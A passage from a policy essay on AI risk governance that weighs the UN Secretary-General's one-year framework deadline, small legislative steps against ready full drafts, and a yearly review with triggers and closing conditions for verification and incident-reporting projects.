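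Offering safety auditors a common format for records requires no vote, and January is a good time to do it. Hashim and colleagues reported that a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors, who will soon have to decide which records to ask for.

### The UN's one-year deadline

On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to begin talks on a framework for managing AI risks and to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models among the framework's elements. The next day, Guterres told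 the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

A year is far too short for a verification treaty, since the seismologists needed three years just to get a mandate. Guterres suggests starting more modestly, with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). But he leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide whether to keep pressing for the deadline. In September Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

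Inspections are therefore unlikely to succeed at the UN for now. Incident reporting is more likely to, because Guterres also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, and a common reporting format already exists. Advocates could propose a short list of required fields for incident reports to the UN and leave verification to the dialogue between Washington and Beijing.

### Small steps or a full draft

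An advocate can ask for a small measure now and build on it, or keep a complete law or treaty ready for a crisis. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, wants Congress to take some steps now and quickly set up a bipartisan commission to work out the rest. Her precedents are the commissions that followed the end of the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The September 11 commission led to a major reform of American intelligence, but slowly. Congress created the commission in November 2002, the commission reported in July 2004, and the reform became law that December. At the same pace, a commission created in March 2027 would lead to a law in the spring of 2029.

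Small steps have led to larger ones elsewhere. The first ozone treaty, in 1985, set no limits on any chemical, but it led to the Montreal Protocol two years later. California passed a narrower law on AI transparency in 2025, after its governor vetoed the 2024 AI bill. By November 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues, California had proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI laboratories. The narrower law may have helped lead to these proposals, but the year's incidents would probably have produced similar ones anyway.

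A small step can also relieve the pressure for a larger one. The 1963 test ban moved American and Soviet nuclear tests underground, where they no longer spread much fallout, and a treaty banning all tests didn't open for signature for another 33 years.

The case for a full draft rests on a finding by Chatham House, a London think tank, that crises tend to activate existing arrangements. Its example is the Montreal Protocol's amendment on HFCs, the gases that replaced CFCs and turned out to warm the climate. An American-led draft was ready years before governments adopted the amendment in Kigali in 2016. This shows that a draft can remain useful for years, but not that drafts work in a crisis, because no sudden emergency forced the decision.

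The Patriot Act is a closer match. President Bush signed it 45 days after the September 2001 attacks, and it included surveillance powers that the Justice Department had wanted for years. Many Americans came to regret parts of it. A ready draft may pass with little scrutiny, so it needs to include safeguards from the start. Without one, the crude measures that IFP fears may come first. In November 2026 voters passed more than 30 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to Hashim. They had no comparable chance to vote for a verified limit on training.

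These are a few cases that suit advocates of each approach, so they are weak evidence for either. The two approaches hardly compete for money, because a full draft needs only a few months of lawyers' time. Chatham House recommends settling a draft's core obligations first and dividing the rest into modules that governments can match to the crisis. An advocate could write the whole draft, then ask governments for individual modules when there is no crisis.

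Several sponsors already want a strong law, so an advocate who started by asking for a commission in January 2027 would be asking for too little. A commission would be a sensible fallback if Trump vetoed the law.

### A yearly review

Once the spending has begun, the advocate needs a fixed date each year to decide what to continue. The review has four parts:

1. Forecast again when each tool will be ready.
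2. Rehearse a crisis.
3. Check whether any item has met the trigger for its next stage.
4. Check whether any item has met its closing condition.

The new forecasts are of little use unless the reviewers compare them with the old ones. If nobody funded the work, a later date is no reason to give up. But if a well-funded team's date slips by a full year at two reviews in a row, the institutions that depend on its tool should stay at their present stage.

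Chatham House recommends table-top exercises, in which officials talk through an invented crisis. IFP similarly thinks official guidelines for a sudden jump in AI capability would be useful mainly for making government and industry plan for the "day after". It doesn't expect anyone to follow the guidelines exactly.

A rehearsal for a political window could take one week. On Monday the organisers announce an invented accident. By Friday the team must have the text of a bill, a budget, a likely sponsor and an engineer who can explain the tool to a committee. The team may discover that the draft uses an agency's old name, or that the only person who understands the record format is on leave. It should fix whatever went wrong and repeat the exercise the next year to see whether it is faster.

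The triggers and closing conditions should be in writing before the first payment. These would suit the five items in the portfolio:

| Item | Trigger for the next stage | Closing condition |
|---|---|---|
| Record format | Two companies have used it for six months | No serious proposal for an agreement would use its records |
| Reserve secretariat | An expert team fails to defeat a verification tool at a pilot site | Outside forecasters put the chance of a usable tool below 5% |
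| Joint experiment | Both sides can explain the differences between their measurements | The other side misses two sessions and won't set a new date |
| AI-arbitration rules | Two companies put them in a contract | No company has adopted them after three years |
| Trigger law | An independent laboratory can measure the trigger | Congress replaces the law or lets it expire |

Closing an item should mean stopping new spending on it. The logs, designs and test results cost little to keep, and later projects may use them, as happened with the Trilateral Initiative's work on warheads.

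### Sunk costs and staff interests

Reviewers find it hard to ignore money they have already spent. In a 1985 experiment by the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer, a theatre gave randomly chosen season-ticket buyers an unexpected discount. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price went to about 4.1 plays and those with discounts to about 3.3, although they all held the same tickets. The gap faded in the second half.

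Past spending matters only insofar as it reduces the cost of finishing. The secretariat in the example costs 6 and pays 40 if verification tools mature, so it is worth starting if the chance of that is above 15%. After the advocate has spent 4, finishing costs only 2 more, so it is worthwhile if the chance is above 5%. If the forecast drops to 10%, she should finish the secretariat, though it would no longer be worth starting. If the forecast drops to 3%, she should stop, despite having already spent 4.

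People who made the original decision are especially bad at stopping a failing project. In a 1976 study by Barry Staw, business students divided research money between two parts of an imaginary company. Those whose first choice did badly gave it about $13 million in the next round, while students who had inherited the same bad choice gave it about $9 million. The person who approved an item should therefore not lead its review.

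The staff of a standing body usually know most about its work, but they may lose their jobs if it closes. If they supply the forecasts, they may keep predicting that the tool they are waiting for is two years away. Forecasts should come from outsiders, and funders could promise the staff a year's pay if the body closes, so that the staff have less to lose by reporting bad news.

A body may also take on a new purpose. The American foundation behind the March of Dimes had raised money to fight polio, and after a vaccine succeeded in 1955, it turned to birth defects. That work did a great deal of good, but if an AI secretariat moved from preparing inspections to giving general advice, nobody would be left to prepare the inspections. Its funders should have to approve any new purpose as if it were a new investment.

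Closing conditions can fail too. UN weapons inspectors left Iraq in March 2003, but the Security Council didn't close their commission until June 2007, partly because governments disagreed about whether the inspectors first had to certify that Iraq had disarmed. They could hardly do so without going back. Outsiders should be able to check a closing condition even if the body has lost its access.

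Funders can also close a body too soon. Congress shut its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 to save about $22 million a year, and members have since tried several times to revive it. Requiring a closing condition to hold at two reviews in a row would protect a useful body from one bad year, though funders would sometimes pay for a useless one for an extra year.
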